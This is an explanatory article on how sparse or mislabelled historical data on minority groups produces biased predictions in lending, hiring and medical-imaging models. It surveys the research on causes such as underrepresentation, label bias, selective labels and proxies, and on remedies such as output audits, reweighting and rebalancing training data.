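# Bias from sparse historical data on minority groups: how it arises and whether auditing outputs can remove it

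## Historical records, minority groups and the meanings of bias

Lenders, employers, police forces and hospitals rank or screen people using statistical models trained on records of earlier cases. When the records hold few cases from a minority group, or hold cases that are wrong or incomplete, the system can put that group at a systematic disadvantage, for instance by refusing its creditworthy applicants more often or missing more of its members' illnesses. A common response is to audit the system's outputs by comparing its decisions across groups once it is in use. Whether an audit can lead to the removal of bias depends on what went wrong in the records and on what people mean by "bias" and "removal".

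In an invented example, a bank has records of 10,000 past loan applications and wants a model to decide on new ones. Of the applicants, 200, or 2 per cent, belonged to a minority group. The bank's loan officers approved six in ten applications from the majority and four in ten from the minority, and a tenth of the borrowers in each group later defaulted. The bank therefore knows the outcomes of 5,880 majority loans, including 588 defaults, and 80 minority loans, including eight defaults. To predict which minority borrowers will default, the model has to rely on those eight cases or on patterns among majority borrowers, which may not hold for the minority.

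### Four faults in the records

Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that "biased data", a common explanation for such trouble, covers too many problems to point towards a solution. They illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and it improves when she collects more photographs of women. The other has a model that rates job candidates and rarely rates women as suitable. He also collects many more records of women, but nothing changes, because his model learns from scores that human assessors gave, and the additional scores have the same bias.

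The smile detector and the bank with its eight defaults both have too few cases, a problem called underrepresentation. The remedy is to collect more cases or give existing ones more weight in training. Suresh and Guttag point out that a group making up 5 per cent of the population will probably get a less reliable model even when the sample mirrors the population exactly. Data can also be sparse within each person's record. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for minority applicants, largely because of "thin" files with few loans or few years of history. Collecting more thin files would not add information to any one of them. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, a paper from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, estimate that 2.7 per cent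 of American adults had no credit record in December 2020 and another 9.8 per cent had a record without a score.

The hiring model had wrong labels. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and label bias means that this record is wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes a real case at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where a member of staff wrote a program to choose applicants for interview. He studied the selection panel's choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95 per cent correlation with the panel's gradings. The panel had been marking down women and people with non-European names, and so did the program. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely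 because of their sex or racial origin. The program matched the panel closely, as intended, so it needed a different target. Using more of the panel's gradings would only have reinforced the bias.

Outcomes are missing when an earlier decision prevented anyone from observing them. A bank, for example, cannot know whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can affect most of a dataset. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications in the 2012 records of LendingClub, a US online lender. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applications, so repayment is unknown for 86 per cent of the file. *Hidden Tails* also notes that the recorded features are not directly comparable, because a rejected application shows the sum requested, while an issued loan may show a sum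 that the credit department had already reduced. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe two shortcuts. A lender can extend the model to kinds of people it never lent to, or assume that everyone it refused would have defaulted. The researchers think such assumptions are unlikely to hold. A sounder but more expensive remedy is to lend to some applicants whom the model would refuse and record whether they repay.

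Finally, proxies are features that reveal group membership even though membership itself is not an input. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, gives the example of a model that uses working hours to recommend redundancies, which may discriminate by sex where more women than men work part-time. Deleting the "sex" column therefore achieves little. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure the strength of proxies by training a second model to guess the group from the remaining columns; the better it guesses, the stronger the proxies. The corresponding remedy is to drop or alter the most revealing features, but this also loses whatever legitimate information they carried.

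One file can have several of these faults at once, and the bank's has at least two. The minority group made up 2 per cent of applicants but only 1.3 per cent of known outcomes, because officers approved its applications at a lower rate. Missing outcomes therefore made the shortage of cases worse. The bank cannot always tell from the file which fault it has. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that faulty measurement and real historical disadvantage leave very similar patterns in the observable statistics, although they call for different corrections. If recorded repayment is lower in one group, the records may be wrong, or they may accurately describe people whom earlier exclusion left poorer. Evidence from outside the file is needed to determine which is true.

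### How a model learns from past cases

Each past loan becomes a row of data containing features, such as income, debts and years in the current job, and a label, which here is whether the borrower repaid. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure runs the rows through the formula, compares each prediction with the label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over all rows. It repeats this until the average error stops falling.

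The procedure minimises average error, so 80 minority rows among 5,960 have very little effect on it. Suppose a gap in employment predicts default in the majority but not in the minority. A weight that penalises such gaps makes thousands of predictions more accurate and a handful less accurate, so it lowers the average error and stays in the model. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* describes a similar case of a bank with too few women in its data, and adds that the model may predict lower repayment for women even if the women in the data repaid more often than the men.

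The computer scientist Moritz Hardt drew the general conclusion from this, in his 2014 essay *How big data is unfair*, that automated decisions tend to favour the statistically dominant group, in the sense that they are more accurate for it. A model might classify the majority well and do no better than a coin toss on a minority. Hardt's argument assumes that what the model learns from the general population does not transfer faithfully to the minority. If the two groups form one homogeneous population, extra cases from either may improve accuracy for both.

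### Reading errors from a table

Suppose the bank's model now judges 10,000 new applicants, again with 200 from the minority. It flags those it predicts will default, and the bank refuses them. Suppose also, unrealistically, that someone knows who would have repaid. The base rate of default, meaning the share of applicants who would actually default, is 10 per cent in both groups.

| | Majority (9,800) | Minority (200) |
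|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused (correct) | 686 | 12 |
| Would default, approved (error) | 294 | 8 |
| Would repay, refused (error) | 882 | 60 |
| Would repay, approved (correct) | 7,938 | 120 |
| **Selection rate:** approved, out of the whole group | 84% | 64% |
| **False positive rate:** refused, out of those who would repay | 10% | 33% |
| **False negative rate:** approved, out of those who would default | 30% | 40% |
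| **Share of flagged people wrongly flagged:** would repay, out of those refused | 56% | 83% |

Overall, the model is right about 8,756 people, an accuracy of 87.6 per cent. Its accuracy is 88 per cent for the majority and 66 per cent for the minority, but the minority is so small that it lowers the total by less than half a point. A developer who compares models by overall accuracy therefore has almost no reason to improve the minority's results. Raising the majority's accuracy by one percentage point adds 98 correct decisions, more than the 68 gained by making the model perfect for the minority.

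The measures below the counts capture different things. An applicant who would repay cares about the false positive rate, the chance that a good borrower gets refused. The bank, which sees only the flag, may care more about how many of the people it flags would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a difference of viewpoint: false positive and false negative rates group people by what they actually do, while the last measure groups them by what the model predicted. The selection rate does not use outcomes.

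That makes the selection rate unusually useful, because a real bank could not fill in this table. It never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot compute the false positive rate or the share wrongly flagged. Data on approved applicants alone is not a reliable substitute. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a gap of zero among accepted people does not guarantee a gap of zero in the population. One popular measure, the share of good borrowers in each group who got a loan, is always 100 per cent for both groups if it is calculated only from people who got loans, however unfair the bank has been. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on actual credit models which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate both accuracy and fairness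 for applicants as a whole.

The bank could instead fill the blanks with predicted outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues show what this does to a comparison of repayment rates:

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Here r is a group's refusal rate and ε is the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among the people refused. The subscript 1 marks the minority and 0 the majority. In the table, the bank refuses 36 per cent of the minority and 16 per cent of the majority. If the predictions understate repayment by ten points in both groups, the error term is −3.6 + 1.6, or −2 points. The same prediction error in both groups creates a false gap between them because the bank refused one group more often.

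Two columns are also a simplification. Bano and Zowghi (2026), researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, warn that a system can look fair on each trait separately and still disadvantage people with a particular combination of traits. Checking for this means dividing the 200 again, by sex or age, but the minority column has only 20 defaulters, so each one already moves the false negative rate by five points.

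### What "bias" means, and what removing it would mean

In ordinary use, and in most law and policy, bias in a system means a systematic disadvantage to a group. Statisticians use the word for estimates that are consistently too high or too low, whether for one group or for everyone, which is less confusingly called "model misfit". Either can occur without the other. A model that overstates everybody's risk of default by two points is misfitted but need not disadvantage any group. Conversely, a model may have no misfit because it correctly predicts lower repayment among people whom banks excluded for decades, yet still perpetuate that exclusion. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that even perfectly measured crime data would reflect an unjust society, including its choices about what counts as a crime.

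In *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, Emory and Grossman (2026) add another sense of bias, the useful tendency of any working system to favor some outputs over others, as when autocorrect changes "teh" to "the". They also write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. That seems too strong, given the crime example, unless "statistical" is defined broadly enough to include accurate data about an unjust world.

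"Removing bias" is just as loose. At its most modest, it means that no gap remains on one chosen measure. The bank could close the gap in selection rates by approving 40 of the 72 minority applicants it refused, which would bring both groups to 84 per cent. If it picks the 40 at random, about 33 will repay and 7 will default. The minority's false positive rate then drops from 33 to about 15 per cent, but its false negative rate rises from 40 to about 75 per cent, further above the majority's 30 per cent.

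A stricter reading is that no gap remains on any measure. In the table this is possible in principle, because both groups default at the same rate and equal error rates would make the other measures equal too. Mitchell and colleagues explain that when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot in general equalise all these measures at once.

On the most ambitious reading, removing bias means that past injustice no longer influences the decisions. The bank cannot establish this from its file, because it depends on what applicants' incomes and credit histories would have been if earlier lenders and employers had behaved differently. Suresh and Guttag raise the same difficulty with image searches for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Accurate data cannot settle whether the search results should reflect that figure, because that is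 a matter of judgement.

These differences affect how flat statements about removing bias should be read. Emory and Grossman say that bias cannot simply be removed from a working system, mainly because the system needs its useful tendencies to function. That is true, but it does not show that the bank must go on refusing good minority borrowers at three times the majority's rate. The ICO means removal in the ambitious sense when it calls discrimination a broader problem that technology cannot realistically "fix", and it then recommends technical measures for reducing it.

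### Output audits

An output audit compares a system's decisions across groups without changing the system. Continuous monitoring means repeating or updating this check as new decisions arrive. The ICO describes an employer that scores CVs automatically and wants to know whether the scores disadvantage applicants of particular religions. The system has no field for religion, but previous occupations may act as a proxy for it. The employer therefore asks a sample of applicants about their beliefs and compares scores and errors between applicants with different beliefs.

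An auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, but the organisation may never have recorded this. The national application form used at St George's did not ask about race, and Lowry and Macpherson noted the irony that protecting minorities requires identifying them. The auditor also needs the right denominator. At St George's, 12 per cent of students had non-European names, a higher share than at most London medical schools and well above the 5 per cent at the Westminster Medical School. Those percentages could not reveal the discrimination at St George's because nobody knew what share of applicants came from each group.

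The bank can compare selection rates if it has a full list of applicants and knows which group each belongs to. To compare error rates, it also needs reliable outcome data, and the outcomes on record may contain the same faults as the old file. Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias is likely to go undetected when the test data contain the same wrong labels as the training data. For example, an auditor who had checked the St George's program against the panel's own gradings would have found almost no errors.

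## Theory of why few records lead to more errors

Training on average error gives each group a pull on the model equal to its share of the data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, derive this for software that marks answers to a Californian science test, where few answers come from pupils still learning English. The average error over all rows is a sum over the two groups:

average error = (n₁/n) × minority's average error + (n₀/n) × majority's average error

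Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of minority and majority rows, and n is their total. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers this sum fastest. That direction is the sum of one part that would improve the fit for the minority and another that would improve it for the majority, each multiplied by that group's share of the rows. In the bank's file the minority's share is 1.3 per cent. In the test data, high-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1 per cent of all answers, so the scoring model learned what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other pupils.

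A small share does harm through this route only if the groups need different weights. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy model with a single weight. The majority's error is lowest when the weight is 0, the minority's is lowest at some other value c, and each error grows with the square of the distance from that group's best weight. If the minority counts δ times as much as the majority, the average error is lowest at δc/(1 + δ). For the bank, δ is 80/5,880. Training therefore moves the weight only 1.3 per cent of the way from the majority's best value to the minority's, so deleting the minority's rows would barely change the model.

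A model with many weights may not have to compromise like this, because it can use some of them to fit the minority without making the majority's predictions worse. Bachoc and colleagues find that such a model learns the minority late. Early training steps mostly follow the majority, and by the time the majority's error is low, the steps are so small that progress is slow. On Adult, a standard set of US census records for predicting who earns over $50,000, accuracy for the minority took 416 per cent more training to reach 90 per cent than accuracy over all rows did. In image tests with one class cut to 1 per cent of its usual size, the extra training was 450 per cent for the smallest network and 145 per cent for the largest. A developer who stops when average accuracy looks good may therefore stop too early for the minority. However, the minority in the census test was high-earning women,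 which mixes the scarcity of a group with the scarcity of an outcome. The researchers also measured accuracy mainly on the training rows, where a model can succeed by memorising.

### Irreducible error, misfit and variance

Proportional pull cannot be the whole explanation. A model trained on the bank's 80 minority loans alone would give the minority all the influence and would probably still be poor. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate the causes with a thought experiment. Suppose the bank could draw many training files of the same size from the same population and train a model on each. The models would sometimes disagree about an applicant, and their most common verdict is the typical prediction. The best possible prediction is the one a lender would make who knew exactly how often people with those recorded features default. A group's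 expected error is then

error = irreducible error + model misfit + variance

Irreducible error is what the best possible prediction still gets wrong, because people with identical files do not all behave alike. Misfit is error from the difference between the typical prediction and the best one, which arises when the formula is too simple for the group, like a straight line fitted to a curve. Variance is error from the scatter of individual models around the typical prediction. For yes-or-no decisions, the terms are multiplied by coefficients, and variance can lower the error, because a model that departs from a wrong typical prediction is right. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences on the three terms, so an advantage on one term can mask a disadvantage on another.

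Having few cases leads to errors mainly by increasing the variance of estimates. Eight of the bank's 80 minority borrowers defaulted, or 10 per cent. Another 80 from the same group could easily have included five defaulters or eleven, which would put the estimate at 6 or 14 per cent. Equally likely chance variation among the 5,880 majority borrowers would move their estimate only between about 9.6 and 10.4 per cent. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) proves, for the estimator it proposes, that when a minority's share is very small, the effective sample size is the total number of cases times that share, which equals the number of minority cases. Extra majority cases therefore hardly help.

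More cases reduce variance, and a more flexible model reduces misfit, though it often increases variance because it has to estimate more weights from the same data. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group, errors rose in both groups because neither model could learn from the other group's cases. Neither more cases nor a more flexible model reduces irreducible error. Only new features can do that, by distinguishing people whose files previously looked identical. For example, a lender with thin credit files might need a record of rent payments.

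Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that when two groups differ in irreducible error, no model can have the same expected error in both unless it gets new information or takes on extra misfit or variance. The gap is zero only if differences in misfit and variance exactly offset the difference in irreducible error, and the best possible model has no misfit or variance. Suppose the lowest achievable error is 5 per cent for the majority and 8 per cent for the minority. Without new features, no model can get the minority's error below 8 per cent, so the only way to equalise the two is to make the majority's predictions worse. Chen and colleagues say that most methods for enforcing equal error rates make this kind of trade, which they think is justified only when the model is already close to the best possible and no further features are available.

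Developers could use the proposition as an excuse by calling any persistent gap irreducible, and that claim is hard to check. Retraining on resampled data gives a usable estimate of variance, but without further assumptions about the data, estimates of irreducible error are not guaranteed to approach the true value as data accumulate.

In Chen and colleagues' case studies, the gaps in error between groups had mixed causes. On the Adult census data, their model wrongly placed 45 per cent of high-earning women below the $50,000 line, against 39 per cent of high-earning men. Enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 rows cut this gap by 40 per cent, which suggests that variance caused part of it, but their fitted curves suggest that about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the error was 41 per cent for women and 16 per cent for men.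 The recorded features may explain men's pay better in those jobs, in which case finer job categories would help. In a third dataset, models that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews made larger errors for books by women. The researchers estimated that more reviews for the less represented gender might close that gap entirely.

Smaller groups do not always fare worse. In the census data, men supply two-thirds of the records, but overall accuracy was higher for women, apparently because men's incomes are harder to predict from the features available. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients. Their model had its lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4 per cent of the total, while White patients made up 71 per cent.

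### What one group's data teaches about another

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, express the effect of case numbers as a formula. For a group with n_g cases in a training set of n,

error = s·n_g^(−p) + t·n^(−q) + d

The term with s falls only as the group's own cases increase, while the term with t falls as cases from any group increase. The exponents p and q set how quickly extra cases help. The constant d is the error that remains with unlimited data, which combines irreducible error with any lasting misfit. If a lender trains a separate model for each group, t is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction and the model reflects this, s is zero. In an intermediate case, income affects default in the same way for everyone, but one group has a higher default rate at every income. The lender can then learn the effect of income from all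 its borrowers, but it needs minority cases to learn the minority's baseline default rate.

Suppose that p and q are both 0.5, that d is 0.05, and that the groups have 10,000 and 100 cases.

| | Majority, 10,000 cases | Minority, 100 cases | Minority with 300 more of its own cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a group's own cases help (s = 1, t = 0) | 6.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Most learning is shared (s = 0.1, t = 1) | 6.1% | 7.0% | 6.5% |

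In the upper row, the minority's error is 1/√100 plus 0.05, and the majority's is 1/√10,000 plus 0.05. In the lower row, both groups have a shared term of about 0.01, and the minority's own shortage adds only another 0.01. The minority is 1 per cent of the data in both rows, but the gap between the groups' errors is nine percentage points in the upper row and less than one in the lower. The harm depends on how much the model learns about the minority from the majority's cases, which nobody can determine from a headcount. The remedy can also require many more cases. With the upper row's exponent of 0.5, halving the part of the error that more cases can remove takes four times as many.

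*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows for linear models that when both groups share one predictor, data from either group can improve predictions for both, but the same mistake in the predictor can still cause larger errors for one group because its features are distributed differently. If the bank misjudges the effect of debt, for example, the mistake matters most in the group whose debts vary most.

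Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. For pictures of animals and vehicles, a group's error depended almost entirely on the number of its own cases. The shared term was larger for census incomes split by sex, online-course certificates split by prior education, and book ratings split by genre. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact values, because quite different parameters fit the same results. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues found such fits so unstable that they used straight lines instead.

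A lender that cares only about average error across all applicants can also use the formula to estimate what mix of cases to collect. When s and p are the same for every group, each group's ideal share of the data is proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p at 0.5, a group that makes up 2 per cent of applicants should supply about 7 per cent of the training cases. Returns diminish within each group, so an extra case from a small group improves the model more than an extra case from a large one. Overrepresenting a minority therefore improves overall accuracy, as well as accuracy for that minority, up to a point.

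### Reweighting and worst-group training

A bank that cannot collect more minority cases can give more weight to the ones it has. Reweighting multiplies each row's error by a chosen weight before the training procedure averages the errors. One common choice of weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the data. For the bank's minority, this is 2 per cent divided by 1.3 per cent, or about 1.5. To give both groups equal influence, the bank would have to weight each minority row about 73 times as heavily as a majority row.

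This corrects the pull on the model, but it adds no information. The bank still has only eight minority defaulters, and each now has the influence of more than 70 majority defaulters, even one who defaulted because of a freak event. If the bank used its actual file to estimate an average default rate in which each group counts for half, the estimate would typically be off by about 1.7 percentage points. With a file of the same size containing 2,980 loans from each group, it would typically be off by about 0.4 points. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that a different mix of cases, with weights to match, would give an estimate with the same expected value and less variance, unless the original weights only allow for how much errors vary within each group.

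Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the highest error of any group instead of the average error. The algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest error. Developers need to know each person's group during training, but the finished model does not use it in the version that *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) describes. The method can go wrong if the worst group has the most irreducible error, since extra weight cannot reduce that error and may make predictions worse for everyone else. A small group's measured error may also be high by chance. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) allows for such uncertainty within each group and reports better worst-group accuracy as a result.

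In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) study situations where the minority is a rarer outcome, or a group whose features barely overlap with the majority's. They prove that in the worst case the avoidable error shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root of the number of minority records, whatever the algorithm and however many majority records it has. At that rate, halving the avoidable error takes eight times as many minority records. Under these conditions, discarding majority records until the groups are equal in size works as well as any more complex method.

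Experiments partly support this. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Chatterji and colleagues cite a test in which discarding 97 per cent of the data gave 85.6 per cent accuracy in the worst group, against 86.9 per cent for the best method. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, discarding data lowered accuracy by nine points, so the worst case does not always occur. Later refinements have brought modest gains, such as the average improvement of one percentage point that *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports over the best earlier method that used the same group information. The proof also allows majority cases to help when the groups overlap strongly and their features predict outcomes in the same way. Chatterji and colleagues doubt that real groups overlap enough, although the large shared term that Rolf and colleagues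 found for census incomes suggests that some do.

Rolf and colleagues compared reweighting with better-balanced data. They held the size of the training set fixed, varied the mix from all one group to all the other, and trained models with and without reweighting. On two image datasets they also tried worst-group training. Both methods helped most when one group had almost no cases and less once the mix was good, but neither helped as much as choosing a good mix. Reweighting made little difference to the census and online-course predictions and made the book-rating predictions worse. Having enough of each group mattered more than exact balance. Overall error barely changed across the middle range of mixes but rose sharply when animals fell below 10 per cent of the pictures, or when patients aged 55 and over fell below 20 per cent of a set of skin-lesion images.

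Choosing a good mix in advance is difficult. Rolf and colleagues took pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews, fitted their formula to each, and used it to plan a larger collection. On average, the planned mix gave a lower worst-group error than either an even split or the population's proportions. But for a collection of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of history books ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent across ten pilots. Extra cases can also make a model worse, which the formula does not allow for. When the researchers removed the largest source of skin-lesion images, which contained 7,401 images, all of benign lesions, the model became better at detecting cancer in images from the other sources. Collecting more data about a minority can also mean more surveillance of its members, or be done without their proper consent.

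### Correct labels and other assumptions

The theory mostly assumes that the training cases are a random sample of each group, but loan officers chose the bank's borrowers. More loans approved in the same way would make predictions more precise for the people officers approve, but might reveal little about everyone else.

The theory's most important assumption is that the labels are correct. When they are, one form of reweighting can make results worse for the minority. This method weights each row by the share of the data that its combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated patients with correct labels. In one set-up, a minority making up a fifth of patients had an illness rate of 13.5 per cent, against 10 per cent in the majority.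 Sick minority patients were therefore more common than they would be if group and illness were unrelated, so each counted as only about 0.8 of a case. With these weights, the model missed about 82 more cases per 10,000 minority patients. The gap in false negative rates narrowed, but roughly three-quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for the minority, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

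If the labels are wrong, the conclusion could be the opposite. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, for which doctors are less likely to screen women from ethnic minorities. If the records understate a minority's illness rate so much that it appears lower than the majority's, the same formula gives more weight to the minority's recorded cases and may partly correct the error. A hospital, like the bank, needs evidence from outside its records to know which situation it is in.

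Chen and colleagues explicitly leave biased labels out of their analysis, and Rolf and colleagues warn that a better mix of cases will not help a group whose labels misrepresent it. In all these formulas, "error" means disagreement with the recorded outcome. Suppose the bank wrongly recorded a tenth of the minority borrowers who repaid as defaulters. The true default rate is 10 per cent, but the recorded rate would tend towards 19 per cent. The bank's estimate would typically fall within about four points of that wrong figure with 80 cases and within half a point with 8,000, when the bank would be almost certain of a default rate nearly twice the true one.

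## Experiments that change a group's share of the training data

Observation alone cannot show whether a small group gets worse predictions because it is small. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model for reading chest X-rays did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who supplied fewer of the training images. But disease may just be harder to see at those ages. The pattern can also be reversed. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) notes that several AI models that write X-ray reports perform worse for White patients, the largest group in their data.

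To isolate the effect of a group's share of the training data, researchers train several models that differ only in that share and compare their results for the group's members on the same task and test set. Most of these experiments also fix the total number of training cases, so adding cases from the group means removing cases from others.

### Sex balance in chest X-rays

A prominent early experiment by Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, supported the common view that balance matters. They trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in a public set of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Images of women made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the training data, and the researchers used the same number of images of each disease for men and women. They measured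 performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Models trained only on men did worse on women, and vice versa. Even when the less represented sex made up 25 per cent of the training data, its average AUC was significantly lower than under balanced training. The pattern held for two other network designs and for CheXpert, a second X-ray collection. Raising one sex's share from 50 to 100 per cent brought that sex no significant improvement. So once half the images were of women, the images of men in the other half were about as useful for diagnosing women as more images of women would have been. The researchers urged regulators to add sex balance to their guidance.

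*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with cleaner data. The NIH collection has up to 184 images of a single patient, so a few people can dominate training. Software extracted the labels from doctors' reports and tended to turn "no change from previous" into "no finding", even when the patient was still ill. Weng and colleagues therefore used one image per patient and preferred images labelled with a disease.

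In most combinations of disease and dataset, the sex with more training images did not always do better, so imbalance cannot be the only cause of the gap. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, models did better on men in the NIH data even after training only on women, while in CheXpert they did better on women. Breast tissue can obscure the lungs, but removing the lower two-fifths of every image did not close the gaps. When the researchers trained pneumothorax models on each dataset and tested them on both, a large gap appeared only on NIH test images, whichever dataset the model was trained on. Something about those images or their labels probably caused the gap, and changing the training mix would not fix that. The mix still affected accuracy, strongly for some diseases, so these results qualify the 2020 finding without overturning it.

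### Deleting a group's records or mislabelling them

Ceccon and colleagues extended the experiment beyond X-rays to seven datasets and eight pairs of groups. They deleted 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the disadvantaged group's training records without replacing them, and did not change the test set. In separate runs, they kept all the records but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, such as by recording high earners as low earners.

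The main measure was the gap between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly identifies, or 100 per cent minus the false negative rate. The outcome is either favourable, such as good credit, or a condition that needs medical attention, so a low rate is bad for the group. The table gives the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the AUC of a model that predicts a person's group, as a measure of how strong the proxies are.

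| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | 80% deleted | All deleted | 20% of positives mislabelled | All positives mislabelled | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income): women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income): unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Compas (reoffending): Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (local crime rates): areas classed as non-white | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
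| Folktables (employment): non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German (credit): people aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| NIH (chest X-rays): women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions): dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Deleting 80 per cent of a group's records changed no gap by more than three points. Deleting all of them significantly widened only two gaps, both for women. In the Adult census data, the result also depended on the model. The table shows results for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the gap grew from 10 to 30 points.

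Removing unmarried people's records from the training data narrowed the gap between them and married people. The model identified 37 per cent of unmarried high earners, up from 29 per cent. Only 7 per cent of unmarried people had high incomes, against 45 per cent of married people, so a model trained only on married people probably predicted high incomes for unmarried people more readily.

Deletion can seem harmless by one measure but not by another. On the skin photographs, Ceccon and colleagues also compared balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. The original model was one point better on dark skin, but after they deleted a fifth of the dark-skin images, it was three points worse.

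Wrong labels did much more damage than missing records. Mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women in the Adult data widened the gap as much as deleting every woman. When all the high-earning women were mislabelled, the model identified 5 per cent of high-earning women in the test set, compared with 60 per cent of high-earning men.

Label errors did more damage when the data contained strong proxies for group membership. The four comparisons with the strongest proxies had the four largest gaps under complete mislabelling. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from the Adult data one by one, the same label errors produced smaller and smaller gaps.

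However, a model can have a small gap between groups and still do a lot of harm. In the Compas data on criminal defendants, where proxies are weak, complete mislabelling left the gap almost unchanged. But the share of non-reoffenders the model correctly identified fell from 85 to 22 per cent among white defendants and from 68 to 7 per cent among Black defendants. Another type of model correctly identified no non-reoffenders in either group, which reduced the gap to zero.

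Ceccon and colleagues suggest that a group with wrong labels may be better off with no training records. When a fifth of the group's positives were mislabelled, deleting its records gave a smaller gap than keeping them in six of the eight comparisons. The evidence is weak because five of the six differences were smaller than their standard deviations, and the sixth was for unmarried people, whose gap narrowed on deletion even when the labels were correct. They also recommend using scarce, well-labelled minority records for testing rather than training, and ask readers not to treat the results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

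### Why label errors harm identifiable groups most

A model that cannot tell which group a person belongs to has to give everyone with the same features the same prediction. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, express this as a sum over groups:

predicted chance of disease = sum of (chance that the image comes from a group × recorded chance of disease for such an image in that group)

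Suppose an image implies a 60 per cent chance of disease, and a hospital's records miss a quarter of the cases in a minority that makes up a fifth of its patients. If the model can recognise minority patients, it learns a chance of 45 per cent for them and 60 per cent for everyone else, so with a cut-off of 50 per cent it classifies the minority patient as healthy. If it cannot tell the groups apart, it learns 57 per cent for everybody (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 45) and still classifies the minority patient as having the disease, because the majority's correct labels keep the estimate above the cut-off.

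In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) tested this by mislabelling 25 per cent of the ill patients in one group as healthy. They used five datasets of chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, and split patients by age, sex, race or skin type, which gave eleven comparisons. To measure how identifiable each group was, they trained a second model to predict a patient's group from the image. Its AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal images to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

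When that AUC was below 0.9, the label errors caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as it became easier to identify, while the other group was mostly unaffected. The AUC was above 0.9 in every chest X-ray comparison, whether the researchers split patients by age, sex or race.

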